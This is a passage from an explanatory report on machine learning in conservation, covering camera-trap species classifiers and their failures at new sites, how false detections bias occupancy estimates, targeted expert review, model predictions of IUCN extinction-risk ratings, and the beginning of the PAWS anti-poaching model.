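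The rule also has weaknesses. It protects only the groups that someone listed at the start. It also rewards exaggeration. If the herders claimed that Mixed was worth 1 to them, its lowest score would fall to 1, and the rule would pick South, the plan they like best. And it treats a score of 4 from one group as equal to a 4 from another, even though one group may lose a view and the other its income.

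The proposal only partly answers Wyborn and Evans's objection, because a story about a forest still has to become a number before it affects the plan. Residents also join the process only after the program has drawn a first map, whereas Araújo would have them help set the goals. Exact solvers offer a simpler way to involve people. Schuster and colleagues point out that these solvers are fast enough to produce new plans during a meeting, so residents could change a target or exclude a sacred site and see the result in seconds, without a model of their preferences.

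Silvestro and colleagues would test the method on simulated stakeholders before trying it with a real community. These are language models instructed to answer as a local official or a community representative might. The tests would show how much feedback it takes to shift a plan, which format works best, and how the program handles contradictory answers, without taking up residents' time. The team restricts the simulated stakeholders to this technical role because language models' training text contains little Indigenous knowledge, and a simulated stakeholder has no authority to agree to anything. The method is still a proposal, and the preprint describes no trial with a real community.

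## Identifying animals in images from places a model has not seen

Planning programs such as CAPTAIN use maps of where species live, which are based on records of animals. For many medium and large land mammals, ecologists collect these records with camera traps, which take pictures when triggered by heat or movement. According to Washington State University's *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days*, a team of students typically needs six or seven months to sort one project's images, of which 60 to 70 percent are often blank.

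Classifiers, programs that name the species in a picture, can sort the images in days. An agency that has just started surveying a forest needs one that works on images from cameras that were not in its training data.

### How a classifier learns the scenery

In most current systems, a detector first draws a box around anything that looks like an animal. A neural network then takes the part of the image inside the box and gives a score to every species on its list. The same formula that turned CAPTAIN's block scores into probabilities is applied to these scores. Because the probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, an animal missing from the list is labeled as one of the listed species unless the system has a way to withhold a species name. SpeciesNet, Google's classifier, gives a genus, a family or just "mammal" when its scores are unclear. It also filters its answers by the country where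 the picture was taken.

Developers train the network on labelled pictures, adjusting its weights to make the correct species more probable. When they use whole pictures, the labels don't show which pixels belong to the animal. A camera trap stays in one place for months, so its pictures share the same rocks and branches. If most of the bobcats in the training set walked past one boulder, the boulder predicts "bobcat" about as well as the cat's ears do, and training reinforces the use of either. Whytock, Świeżewski and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data*, point out that this problem is worse for rare species, which may appear at only a few cameras.

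*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) uses images of cows to illustrate the problem. A commercial program correctly labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture, with 99 percent confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

They then measured the effect with 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained classifiers on pictures taken on even days at ten of the cameras, and tested them on pictures taken on odd days at the same cameras and on pictures from nine others. All the cameras were in one region with the same animals, and the mix of species was similar in both groups, so the main difference was the change of scene. On whole pictures, the error rate rose from 19 percent at familiar cameras to 41 percent at new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal first lowered the rates to 8 and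 20 percent, but the error still more than doubled at new cameras. A crop still includes some background, and the light and camera angle also differ between cameras.

A larger test came with *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets for measuring distribution shift. Its wildlife part, iWildCam, has 203,029 pictures from 323 cameras in several countries and 182 labels, one of them for empty pictures. The main score was macro F1. For each species, F1 combines precision *P* (the share of reports that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of real cases that are found):

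$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro F1 is the plain average over all species, so a species with ten pictures counts as much as one with ten thousand.

| Test | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Beery and colleagues, whole pictures, accuracy | 81% | 59% |
| Beery and colleagues, cropped animals, accuracy | 92% | 80% |
| *WILDS*, accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| *WILDS*, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |

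In the iWildCam test, accuracy fell by four points while macro F1 fell by sixteen. About a third of the pictures are empty and a few common species appear in many of the rest, so a model can keep most of its accuracy while getting much worse at identifying the species conservationists care about most. *WILDS* also reports results for three training methods meant to make models more reliable across cameras. The best raised macro F1 from 31.0 to 32.8, and the other two lowered it.

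### SpeciesNet at new sites in 2026

Developers have since trained on far more pictures and made cropping standard. Birch and Morris (2026) report in *Where wild things roam* that SpeciesNet was trained on more than 65 million images and covers 2,498 categories. On images from camera projects that Google had kept out of training, it detected animals in 99.4 percent of the images that contained them. It gave a species name in 83 percent of cases, and 94.5 percent of those names were correct, so it identified the right species in about 78 percent of cases.

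Tests by others have produced lower figures. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, ran SpeciesNet on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. It named the right species in 53.0 percent of all the images, but in only 34.2 percent of those from the Malawian woodland. SpeciesNet detected the animals almost every time, but named a species in only 57 percent of the images. Those names were right 93.6 percent of the time, nearly the same as in Google's own test. In another 32 percent of the images, it gave a correct but less specific label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Fergus counted these as errors because a ranger waiting for an alert about one species can't use them.

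SpeciesNet therefore became less informative at these sites but not much less trustworthy, which is better than the reverse. Users should still expect gaps to be concentrated in certain species, since it found fewer than a quarter of the roan antelopes, aardvarks and rhinoceroses.

A classifier trained on 52,292 images of 33 kinds of African animals reached 90.1 percent on the same test, and did about equally well in desert, savanna and woodland. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) reports a similar gap in Britain. On 20,212 pictures from a citizen-science project, SpeciesNet scored 59.0 percent and a model tuned to British species scored 88.8 percent. Fergus built the British model, so an independent comparison would be useful.

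Much of a local model's advantage can come from having labels for the exact local species. DeepFaune, a general European model, scored 56.5 percent in the British test when only exact species counted. When Fergus also accepted its coarser labels, such as "squirrel" for either of Britain's two species, it scored 91.4 percent, slightly above the British model. "Squirrel" may be enough for a survey of woodland mammals, but a trap meant to catch invasive grey squirrels and spare protected red ones has to distinguish between them.

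A model that works well at a site may still do worse there later, because vegetation and the mix of animals change with the seasons. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) followed 546 cameras over time. According to Fergus's summary, large general-purpose biology models did poorly at many of the sites and still needed adapting to each one.

### Fifty animals in ten thousand pictures

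Even a classifier with low error rates can produce mostly false reports of a rare species. Suppose a survey collects 10,000 images, 50 of which show a forest cat. The classifier reports the cat in 90 percent of the images that show one (its recall) and in 1 percent of the images that don't (its false-positive rate). It reports the cat correctly in 45 images and falsely in about 100. Of the roughly 145 reports, 45 are true, so precision is about 31 percent.

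In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and a share π of images that show the species:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Keeping *r* at 90 percent and *f* at 1 percent, and changing only how common the species is, gives these results:

| Images of the species in 10,000 | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |
| 500 | 450 | 95 | 83% |
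| 50 | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| 5 | 4 or 5 | about 100 | 4% |

The classifier in the third row is 99 percent accurate. A program that never reported the cat would be 99.5 percent accurate, which is one reason overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier identifies rare species. The table also shows that a precision figure from one reserve doesn't apply to another where the animal is scarcer, even if the classifier works equally well in both. If it works less well at the new site and *f* doubles to 2 percent, precision for the cat falls from 31 to 18 percent.

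A classifier with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong most of the time when it reports a rare class. Whytock and colleagues had a catch-all "bird" label for birds outside their named groups, and about 0.1 percent of their test images belonged to it. The classifier's false-positive rate for this label was below 1 percent, but its precision was 11.2 percent. In the African test, the regional model labelled 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins. The test images contained no giant pangolins, so every report of one was false, although the model was right 90 percent of the time overall. Poachers hunt pangolins heavily, and a ranger team that trusted those labels could have spent weeks guarding the wrong place.

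### How false sightings inflate occupancy

Ecologists seldom want the labels for their own sake. They often want to know a species' occupancy, the share of sites where it lives. Counting the sites with a sighting gives too low a figure, because an animal can live near a camera and never walk past it. An occupancy model corrects for this by using repeated surveys of the same sites. It estimates two quantities, the probability ψ that a site is occupied and the probability *p* of detecting the species in one survey of an occupied site. Over *J* surveys, the share of sites with at least one detection should be:

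$$\psi\left(1-(1-p)^J\right)$$

If a species lives at 40 of 100 camera sites and each of those 40 cameras has a 30 percent chance of detecting it in any one week, the cameras will miss it entirely at 24 percent of the occupied sites over four weeks (0.7⁴) and record it at about 30. Those 30 sites will have a detection in 1.6 of the four weeks on average. From that pattern, the model estimates that *p* is 0.3 and that about a quarter of the occupied sites had no detection, which gives the correct total of 40 occupied sites.

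The standard model assumes that every detection is real. If a classifier has a 3 percent chance each week of wrongly reporting the species at each of the 60 empty sites, about seven of those sites get at least one false report over four weeks, and the species seems to be present at 37 sites. Nearly all seven have only one report, which the model treats as evidence that the animal is hard to detect. The estimate of *p* therefore falls to 0.26, which implies that 30 percent of occupied sites went unrecorded, and estimated occupancy is 53 percent instead of 40.

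In this example 87 percent of the weekly detections are correct, which many people would accept. An agency that had agreed to step in when the species occupied fewer than half the sites would do nothing. If the false reports began between two surveys, perhaps because somebody had moved the cameras or installed a new classifier, the agency would wrongly conclude that the species had recovered.

### When model labels gave the same answer

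Whytock and colleagues trained a classifier on 347,120 images from Gabon, Cameroon and the Republic of Congo, covering 26 species or groups. They then tested it in Gabon on 23,868 images from 227 cameras that had supplied no training images. An expert labelled the same images. The researchers fitted occupancy models to both sets of labels and compared the estimates for each camera site.

For leopard, golden cat and forest elephant, the expert-based and model-based estimates agreed well once the researchers dropped labels below 90 percent confidence. The expert-based estimates explained 91 percent of the variation in the model-based ones for leopard and 82 percent for each of the other two species. For chimpanzees they explained about 10 percent, and changing the confidence threshold didn't help.

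The classifier's scores on individual chimpanzee images gave little warning of this. With labels below 70 percent confidence removed, its precision for chimpanzees was 83.5 percent and its recall 88.4 percent. Whytock and colleagues suspect that it missed too many real chimpanzees. But its recall for golden cats was lower, at 78 percent, and the occupancy estimates for that species were still accurate. Precision was lower for chimpanzees than for the other three species, so false detections at sites without chimpanzees may be a better explanation. Either way, only the comparison with expert labels revealed the problem.

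Researchers from Washington State University and Google ran a similar test of SpeciesNet, without human review, on images from Washington State, Glacier National Park in Montana and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala. According to Washington State University, the results on where animals live and which conditions affect them matched those from expert labels in roughly 85 to 90 percent of cases. This is consistent with SpeciesNet's modest species accuracy in Africa, because its main fault there was not naming a species, and occupancy models are designed to allow for missed animals.

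The comparison covered a small subset of species, and rare and easily confused ones remained a problem. The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), a plain-language summary of an article in the same journal, recommends full automation particularly to programmes that monitor threatened species. Many threatened species are rare, so these programmes should be the most careful about skipping human checks. In *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2026) also found that the quality and quantity of training data affect the ecological results.

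### What the remedies cost

For a rare species, the simplest remedy is for people to check every image in which the model reports it. The model reported the forest cat in about 145 images. Whytock and colleagues estimate that people label 125 to 500 camera-trap images an hour, so checking these takes 17 to 70 minutes and removes the false sightings. Finding the five cats the model missed takes 20 to 79 hours, because people have to go through the other 9,855 images. Idaho's wildlife agency uses SpeciesNet for a first pass before people verify the identifications, and the British Bat Survey's experts similarly check uncertain calls.

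An agency can use a local test set to estimate what error rates to expect. Checking the reports already gives precision. Recall is harder to measure, because a random sample of 1,000 images would contain only about five of the cat. The test images also have to come from cameras that did not supply training images, which is easy to get wrong. Fergus found that 1,039 of the 21,640 images first chosen for the British test were exact copies of images in the training archive, and removed every sequence that contained one. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which describes another British model, acknowledges that its test doesn't show how well the model would perform at a new site.

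An agency can also retrain a classifier on local animals. Fergus got about the same accuracy with a tenth of the training data as with all of it. That tenth was 4,270 cropped images of animals, about 150 for each label, and training took 22 minutes on one graphics processor. The variety of the images also matters. AIhub's *Wildlife researchers train AI to better identify animal species* (2025) reports that a bighorn sheep model, which Oregon State University researchers trained on 10,000 images, did about as well at new sites in the same region when its training images had enough different backgrounds. The computing is cheap, but getting labelled images is expensive, and 150 may not exist for the rarest species.

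Counting only labels above a confidence threshold can improve accuracy, but it discards data. In Gabon, a threshold of 70 percent brought the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its success on images with and without a species) to about 90 percent but discarded about a quarter of the labels. The right threshold depends on the species and the question. Stricter thresholds greatly improved occupancy estimates for elephants, but they made counts of species per site too low because species seen only once or twice dropped out. A threshold also relies on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Distribution shift can disrupt that match, so 70 percent confidence may correspond to a different accuracy in another forest.

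Thresholds discard information by turning every score into a yes or a no. Some newer occupancy models keep the score and use it as evidence. Suppose the chance of detecting the species on a given day at an occupied site is 30 percent, or odds of 3 to 7. If that day's score is five times as typical of real sightings as of false ones, the odds of a real sighting become 15 to 7, or 68 percent. The model uses that probability instead of recording the day as a definite yes or no.

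### Choosing which images people check

*Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, a September 2026 preprint by Haucke, Harrell and colleagues, combines such a model with a method for choosing what an expert should check next. The combined system, called ACORN, first learns what the scores mean, using all the scores and whatever labels the expert has provided so far, and then fits the occupancy model. For each unchecked item, it estimates how much a yes or a no from the expert would reduce uncertainty about which sites are occupied and which conditions matter. The expert checks a batch of the most informative items, and the process repeats. Under this rule, a doubtful picture is of little use to check if its camera has already recorded the species many times, but it may be very useful if that camera has no confirmed sighting.

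The team tested it on camera-trap images, using SpeciesNet's scores for the 25 most common species, and on forest sound recordings, using scores from Perch, Google's sound classifier, for the 50 most common birds. People had already labelled both data sets, so the program simulated an expert by revealing the stored labels for 25 camera-days or five recordings at a time. The team used an occupancy model fitted to all the human labels as the reference.

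Before any checking, the camera-trap estimates that kept the scores reached 0.89 on a combined measure of agreement with that standard, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.42 for a model without scores. Choosing which camera-days to check then reduced the expert's work further. The table gives the median number of camera-days, each with about 35 images, that an expert had to check per species.

| Goal | No scores, random order | Scores, random order | Scores, highest first | ACORN |
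|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site probabilities within 5 points of the standard, on average | 825 | 375 | 125 | 50 |
| Nearly the same ranking of sites (correlation of 0.95) | 600 | 200 | 75 | 50 |

Haucke and colleagues estimate that ACORN cuts expert time from 125.4 hours to 3.5 hours per species for the camera traps, and from 217 hours to 10 for the recordings. Checking the highest scores first, without ACORN, would save much of that time, taking about 9 hours per species for the camera traps. For the recordings, this simpler rule was slightly quicker than ACORN on one of the four measures, the conditions that affect how easily a bird is detected.

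The method also saves less time as the number of species grows, because someone who goes through every image once can note all the animals in them. Twenty-five species at 3.5 hours each would take about 88 hours if each species required checking different images, which is still less than the 125 hours needed to go through every image. Fifty bird species at 10 hours each would take 500 hours, more than twice as long as listening to every recording once. Overlap would lower both totals, and Haucke and colleagues list models that handle several species together as future work. For now, the method suits a survey with a few target species better than a full inventory.

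An agency would also need to know when to stop labelling, because it won't have a complete set of human labels for comparison. The preprint's tests support stopping when no remaining item is likely to add much information, or when new labels no longer change the estimates. These rules and the savings were tested only on common species. The team left out the rarest ones because even complete human labels don't give a reliable occupancy estimate for them. Assessors face the same shortage of records when they judge how close such species are to extinction.

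## Estimating extinction risk for species with few records

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has listed threatened species since the 1960s and produces the Red List, the international register of extinction risk. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) reports 172,620 assessed species, 48,646 of them threatened. Governments consult the ratings when deciding which species to protect by law and which to keep out of international trade. Donors use them to choose projects, and companies use them to check what a mine or road might harm. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 100 countries with their own red lists. Yet only about 8 percent of described species have a rating, according to *Identifying hotspots of faunal data deficiency to direct urgent research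 and monitoring*, and many of those are rated "Data Deficient".

### From records to a category

Assessors, most of them unpaid specialists, compare the evidence about a species with five criteria, lettered A to E. A species needs to meet only one, and it goes into the highest category for which it qualifies. Three categories count as threatened. These are the main thresholds in the criteria that IUCN (2012) publishes:

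| Criterion | Critically Endangered | Endangered | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fall in population over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| B. Extent of occurrence, below | 100 km² | 5,000 km² | 20,000 km² |
| B. Area of occupancy, below | 10 km² | 500 km² | 2,000 km² |
| C. Adults in a population that is still declining, fewer than | 250 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
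| D. Adults, whatever the trend, fewer than | 50 | 250 | 1,000 |
| E. Calculated chance of extinction, at least | 50% in ten years or three generations | 20% in 20 years or five generations | 10% in 100 years |

Criterion A requires a larger decline when the cause is understood, reversible and no longer acting. To meet criterion B, a species must have a small range and meet two of three conditions: a continuing decline, extreme fluctuations, and either severe fragmentation or few locations (one for Critically Endangered, up to five for Endangered, up to ten for Vulnerable).

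Extent of occurrence and area of occupancy both measure a species' range. The extent of occurrence is the area of the smallest polygon, with no inward corners, that encloses every site. The area of occupancy is the total area of the occupied squares on a grid of two-kilometre squares. A shrub found in 30 squares, each covering four square kilometres, has an area of occupancy of 120 square kilometres. If it grows at four locations and farmers are clearing its forest, it is Endangered.

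Both measures depend heavily on the records. A species needs records in 500 squares to reach the Vulnerable threshold of 2,000 square kilometres, so one with 200 records falls below it even if it is common. The extra conditions stop assessors from listing it for that reason alone. A misidentified record can instead make the range look too large. Suppose all the true records of a lizard lie in a block of 40 by 50 kilometres. One misidentified lizard 800 kilometres away could stretch the polygon from 2,000 to about 22,000 square kilometres, which is over the Vulnerable limit.

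### What "Data Deficient" means

Under the IUCN (2024) guidelines, assessors should rate a species Data Deficient only when they have too little information on its numbers or distribution to judge its extinction risk. An example is a plant found only where botanists first collected it, with no information about its present state or any threats. The rating is right if every category from Least Concern to Critically Endangered is equally plausible. But if satellite images show that loggers have cleared most of a beetle's forest, assessors should use that evidence to choose a category, even if nobody has counted the beetles.

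*Identifying hotspots of faunal data deficiency* counts 16,355 Data Deficient species among 112,432 assessed, or about 15 percent. Akçakaya and colleagues report that the share has fallen over the past decade, probably because of better data and clearer guidance.

IUCN warns against treating Data Deficient species as safe, and suggests giving them as much attention as threatened species until someone can assess them. Researchers often leave them out or assume they are safe. *Threat reduction must be coupled with targeted recovery programmes*, a 2025 study of birds, counted all 41 Data Deficient birds as Least Concern. That did little harm, because they make up 0.4 percent of bird species and don't appear to be at higher risk than the rest. But more than a thousand amphibian species are Data Deficient, and the same assumption could hide hundreds of threatened ones.

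### How a model predicts a rating

A model can learn from species that have ratings and then estimate ratings for those that don't. Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues (2022), in *More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened*, began with 28,363 assessed species, including mammals, fish, corals and some plants, and classed each as threatened or not threatened.

For each species, the team collected its IUCN range map, its habitats, its broad taxonomic group, and records from 2010 to 2020 in public archives. They then summarised conditions across its range, including climate, deforestation, pesticide use, roads and dams. No global data on poaching exist, so they used national measures of development and corruption as a stand-in. They narrowed more than 400 inputs to 270, trained 220 models, and combined 23 of them into one, which gives each species a score between 0 and 1.

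The score estimates how likely a species is to belong in a threatened category, not how likely it is to go extinct. A frog could score 0.95 because it almost certainly qualifies as Vulnerable, yet have a far lower chance of dying out this century. Criterion E requires a calculated chance of extinction, so the score can't meet it.

The inputs are also coarse because Borgelt and colleagues averaged their maps over squares about 56 kilometres wide at the equator to save computing time. If a frog lives in 20 square kilometres of cloud forest on a ridge, the model receives average conditions for an area more than 150 times as large, including any farms in the valley.

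Other researchers have used neural networks to predict the individual categories, as Zizka, Silvestro and colleagues, one of whom leads CAPTAIN, did for orchids in 2021. Their model put 75.7 percent of the orchids in Least Concern, according to *Effectiveness of South Africa's network of protected areas*. Related software, IUCNN, lets others train such networks. *Extinction Risk Assessment and Conservation of the Pachypodium Under Climate Change*, a 2025 study of a group of succulent plants, used it with 37 environmental factors and assigned each species its most likely category.

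Keeping only the most likely category discards much of the result. If a model gives a tree a 40 percent chance of Least Concern, 30 percent of Near Threatened and 30 percent of Vulnerable, the tree is labelled Least Concern despite a 30 percent chance that it is threatened. A category can nearly disappear as a result. In *Global Estimation and Mapping of the Conservation Status of Tree Species*, the model placed 4 of 21,691 trees in Near Threatened, while assessors had placed 6.4 percent of the trees they rated there. At that rate, the model would have placed about 1,390 trees in the category.

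A single probability also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. The 2025 bird study produced 1,000 estimates of each probability for each species. Two birds might both average 50 percent, with one bird's estimates ranging from 45 to 55 and the other's from 5 to 95. Assessors would probably learn more from new fieldwork on the second bird.

### What the predictions found

Borgelt and colleagues applied their model to 7,699 Data Deficient species and labelled 4,336 of them, or 56 percent, as threatened. Among species with enough data for a rating, the share was 28 percent. For amphibians, the model labelled 960 of 1,130 Data Deficient species as threatened.

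The estimated number of threatened species depends on whether one counts the labels or adds up the scores. The Data Deficient species had an average score of 43 percent. If the scores were calibrated, the expected number would be about 3,300, a thousand fewer than the labels give. Either number supports the conclusion that these species are at higher risk as a group.

Other models disagree on the size of the difference. Borgelt and colleagues labelled 59 percent of Data Deficient reptiles as threatened. *Automated assessment reveals that the extinction risk of reptiles is widely underestimated*, published the same year, estimates 29 percent. An earlier study of 292 land reptiles, which Borgelt and colleagues cite, found 19 percent. The studies covered different sets of species, which explains some of the gap, but planners are still left with estimates that differ threefold.

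Plants may differ from animals. *Effectiveness of South Africa's network of protected areas* predicts that 32 percent of the country's Data Deficient plants are threatened. It suggests that many poorly recorded species live in remote places that few people visit, so they may be both little known and fairly safe. But a frog that lives on one ridge may have few records because it is rare. The number of records alone is not enough to tell these two cases apart.

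### A lopsided set of examples

Plants make up about 45 percent of assessed species, vertebrates 38 percent and invertebrates 17 percent, and assessors have covered only a tiny fraction of the world's insects and fungi. Within a group, they have often started with the species they were worried about. Suppose a group has 1,000 orchid species, 200 of them threatened, and botanists assess 100 of the threatened species and 100 others. Half of the assessed species are threatened, compared with a fifth of the whole group, so a model trained on them will tend to overstate the risk to the rest. One remedy is to assess a representative sample of a group, as the project behind *Green Plants in the Red* did for plants.

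Records of where species live are also uneven, clustering near roads and in wealthier countries. A tree that grows throughout a roadless forest may have records only where a highway crosses the forest's edge, so its mapped range will be small and have a high road density. Range size, the number of occupied squares and road density were among the inputs that Borgelt and colleagues' model relied on most, so the tree could receive a high risk score because botanists recorded it only near the highway.

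Predictions of extinction risk depend heavily on range estimates, which are limited when records are scarce. *The use and misuse of herbarium specimens in evaluating plant extinction risks* describes an early plant model that correctly classified all but one of 81 species when it had detailed range data, but the species most in need of a prediction don't have such data. The tree study left 6,238 species without a prediction for lack of records. *Caution Needed When Predicting Species Threat Status for Conservation Prioritization* describes an earlier attempt to cover all land plants, which made predictions only for species with at least five records. It covered more than 150,000 species, and its predictions were correct for 73 to 82 percent of those that could be checked.

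### Why a random test flatters the model

Researchers usually test such a model by withholding some of the assessed species at random and checking how well it predicts their ratings. In cross-validation, they split the species into, say, ten groups, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been the test group.

Randomly splitting species into training and test data leaves close relatives and neighbours in both sets. If ten related frog species on one mountain are all declining from the same disease, seven or eight might land in the training data and the rest in the test data. The model can then get the test species right by treating them like the others, without learning anything that would help with a frog on a mountain nobody has surveyed.

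Suppose a model correctly predicts the extinction risk of 90 percent of species with a close relative in the training data and 60 percent of those without one. If 80 percent of the test species have such a relative, its accuracy on the test will be 84 percent. If only 20 percent of the Data Deficient species do, its accuracy on them will be 66 percent.

Borgelt and colleagues held out 6,857 species for testing and kept the balance of threatened and other species within each family, so most families appeared in both the training and test data. They also ran a better test, comparing the model's labels for 123 Data Deficient species with the new ratings IUCN published after they had trained the model. The percentages below combine their counts for marine and other species.

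| | Random test (6,857 species) | Data Deficient species rated later (123 species) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened, according to assessors | 25% | 50% |
| Labels that matched the assessors' | 85% | 76% |
| Threatened species that the model found | 79% | 77% |
| Other species wrongly labelled threatened | 13% | 25% |
| "Not threatened" labels that were wrong | 7% | 23% |

Labelling every species "not threatened" would have scored 75 percent in the random test, only ten points below the model. In the later test, giving every species the same label would have scored about 50 percent, so the model's 76 percent is a useful result. The model also labelled 63 species as threatened in total, close to the assessors' 62.

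The errors on individual species matter more to anyone deciding what to protect. The model wrongly flagged 15 of the 61 species that weren't threatened. That is roughly double the earlier rate, though with so few species the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 37 percent. The "not threatened" labels became much less reliable, mostly because a larger share of the species were threatened. Even with the error rates of the random test, about 20 percent of those labels would be wrong in a group where half the species are threatened. Borgelt and colleagues drew confidence from the random test, in which 7 to 8 percent of the labels were wrong, but that figure doesn't apply to the species they built the model for.

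Even the later test may overestimate accuracy for species still rated Data Deficient. These may be harder to predict than the 123 species in the test, for which assessors had found enough information to assign a rating.

Researchers can test a model more fairly, without waiting for new ratings, by leaving whole families or regions out of the training data and testing the model on those. The test should match the intended use. Holding out every frog in Madagascar is right for a model that will rate frogs in an unassessed country, but too harsh for one that will fill a few gaps in a country where assessors have rated most frogs.

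All these tests measure agreement with assessors, who can also be wrong. Akçakaya and colleagues point out that nobody can check the Red List just by waiting to see which species go extinct, because a listing often prompts people to save the species. They cite a study in which assessors rated extinct species using data gathered before the species vanished. The assessors put the extinct species in high-risk categories and their surviving relatives in low ones, but they varied considerably in how they interpreted the same evidence. A model trained on ratings learns these differences in judgment as well as the biological patterns.

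### Sorting the queue

Ammar and colleagues call this use of models triage, and cite Bachman and colleagues' 2024 work on flowering plants as an example. The model ranks species, and specialists then assess them. If a team can assess 100 of 1,000 Data Deficient species, and half are threatened, picking at random should find about 50 threatened ones. Picking from those the model labelled threatened would find about 76, based on the success rate in Borgelt and colleagues' later test. A species wrongly labelled threatened uses up one assessment, and the assessor corrects the label.

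More than 8,000 amphibian species are on the Red List, and their ratings go out of date. Re:wild, a conservation organisation, describes how researchers used species' traits, climate and changes in land use to predict which amphibians were most likely to change category, so that specialists could reassess those first.

Triage can still do harm if nobody ever reviews the species ranked lowest. In the later test, the model labelled 14 of the 62 threatened species "not threatened". A team that always started with the highest scores might not reach these species for years, so it should set aside some of its time for species chosen at random from the rest. Reviewing them would also give the model's developers new examples of the kind they lack.

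The greater danger is that people use a predicted category as if it were an assessment. If protecting a species costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, a "not threatened" label that is wrong 23 percent of the time doesn't justify leaving the species unprotected. IUCN asks people not to treat Data Deficient species as safe, so replacing that category with a predicted "Least Concern" could reduce a species' protection.

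Other studies already use these predictions. *Widespread homogenization of plant communities in the Anthropocene* used the predictions for 150,000 land plants in its scenarios of future extinctions. It counted a species as extinct if the species had a high enough probability of being in any category other than Least Concern, and it explains that it uses "extinction" loosely. Readers can't tell from the resulting map alone which projected losses are based on a specialist's judgement and which on a model. *Caution Needed When Predicting Species Threat Status* accepts that automation is attractive, with 9 percent of plants assessed by 2019, but urges caution about using it to set global priorities.

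### What IUCN's rules allow

IUCN does not accept a threatened or Near Threatened rating unless the assessor states which criterion the species meets and documents the evidence. A model that outputs only "Endangered" provides neither. *Inferring the extinction risk of marine fish to inform global conservation priorities* (2024) reports no known use of such predictions in official assessments and states that models "will never replace" direct evaluation based on good data.

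Assessors may use models for parts of the work. The 2024 guidelines let them estimate a species' range from a map of suitable habitat if they check the map against data not used to make it, estimate how much of the habitat the species actually occupies, and convert the result to the standard grid squares. They can also use satellite data on forest loss as evidence of decline. A web tool called sRedList automates several of these calculations but leaves the rating to the assessor.

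*Modelling the probability of meeting IUCN Red List criteria to support reassessments* (Henry, 2024) brought prediction closer to the Red List rules, using models developed on the world's birds to estimate the probability that a species meets each criterion. An assessor who learns that a parrot probably meets criterion A knows to look for evidence of a decline, and can reject the prediction if there is none. *Accurate Predictive Modeling of Conservation Status in Animal Species Using Supervised Learning* (2025) added genetic diversity as an input, though species with hardly any records are unlikely to have many DNA samples.

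*Models used for Red List assessments underestimate climate-related extinction risk* (Keuth, Fritz and Zurell, 2026) tested the climate methods in the Red List guidelines on simulated species with known fates. Models that predict range from climate gave adequate warning for species whose ranges shrank in place, but consistently underestimated the risk to species whose ranges moved, as many species' ranges must when the climate warms.

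IUCN's rules for changing a rating reflect the unequal harm of underestimating and overestimating risk. A species moves to a higher threat category without delay, but to a lower one only after it has met none of the higher category's criteria for five years, unless the original rating was a mistake. A model that recalculated every rating each month would need a similar delay before lowering one. IUCN (2025) passed a resolution on developing a policy and guidance for AI in conservation, welcoming its use in monitoring and decision support but raising concerns about environmental and social harm.

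## Deciding where rangers patrol: the PAWS poaching model

Borgelt and colleagues' extinction-risk model had no direct data on poaching, but parks have some because rangers record what they find on patrol. The computer scientist Milind Tambe's research group worked with conservation agencies to build the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS), which uses these records to predict where rangers are likely to find signs of poaching.

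Many poachers hide wire nooses, called snares, in the vegetation, and rangers have to search large areas to find them. Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia covers 4,300 square kilometres and had 72 rangers when Xu, Gholami and colleagues tested PAWS there (*Stay Ahead of Poachers*, 2019). *The tech inside Uganda's militarised conservation state* (Oluka, Schramski and Ngwenya, 2026) reports that Uganda had one ranger for every 30 square kilometres in 2022, while the international recommendation is one for every five to ten.

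*Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that rangers remove only about 10 percent of snares. Rangers also rarely meet the people who set them. In Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, rangers logged 89,491 observations from 2010 to 2016. Of these, 2,063 concerned poaching, 111 were sightings of poachers, and 54 led to an arrest or a fine.

### From game theory to prediction

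PAWS began in 2014 as an application of game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose. Suppose rangers can guard one of two waterholes each day. A poacher would catch ten animals at the first waterhole or five at the second, but none at a guarded one. If the rangers always guard the first, the poacher goes to the second and catches five. If they guard the first on two days out of three, chosen at random, and the second on the other days, the poacher averages 3.3 animals at either waterhole.

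Real poachers don't calculate so neatly, and rangers don't know what each place is worth to them. Early versions of PAWS therefore included a model of how people depart from the best choice. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a more elaborate behavioural model followed in 2016 but proved brittle in practice. A set of decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, then gave more accurate predictions in less time. The project has since learned poachers' habits from patrol records and used game theory mainly to plan routes.

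### What the model learns from

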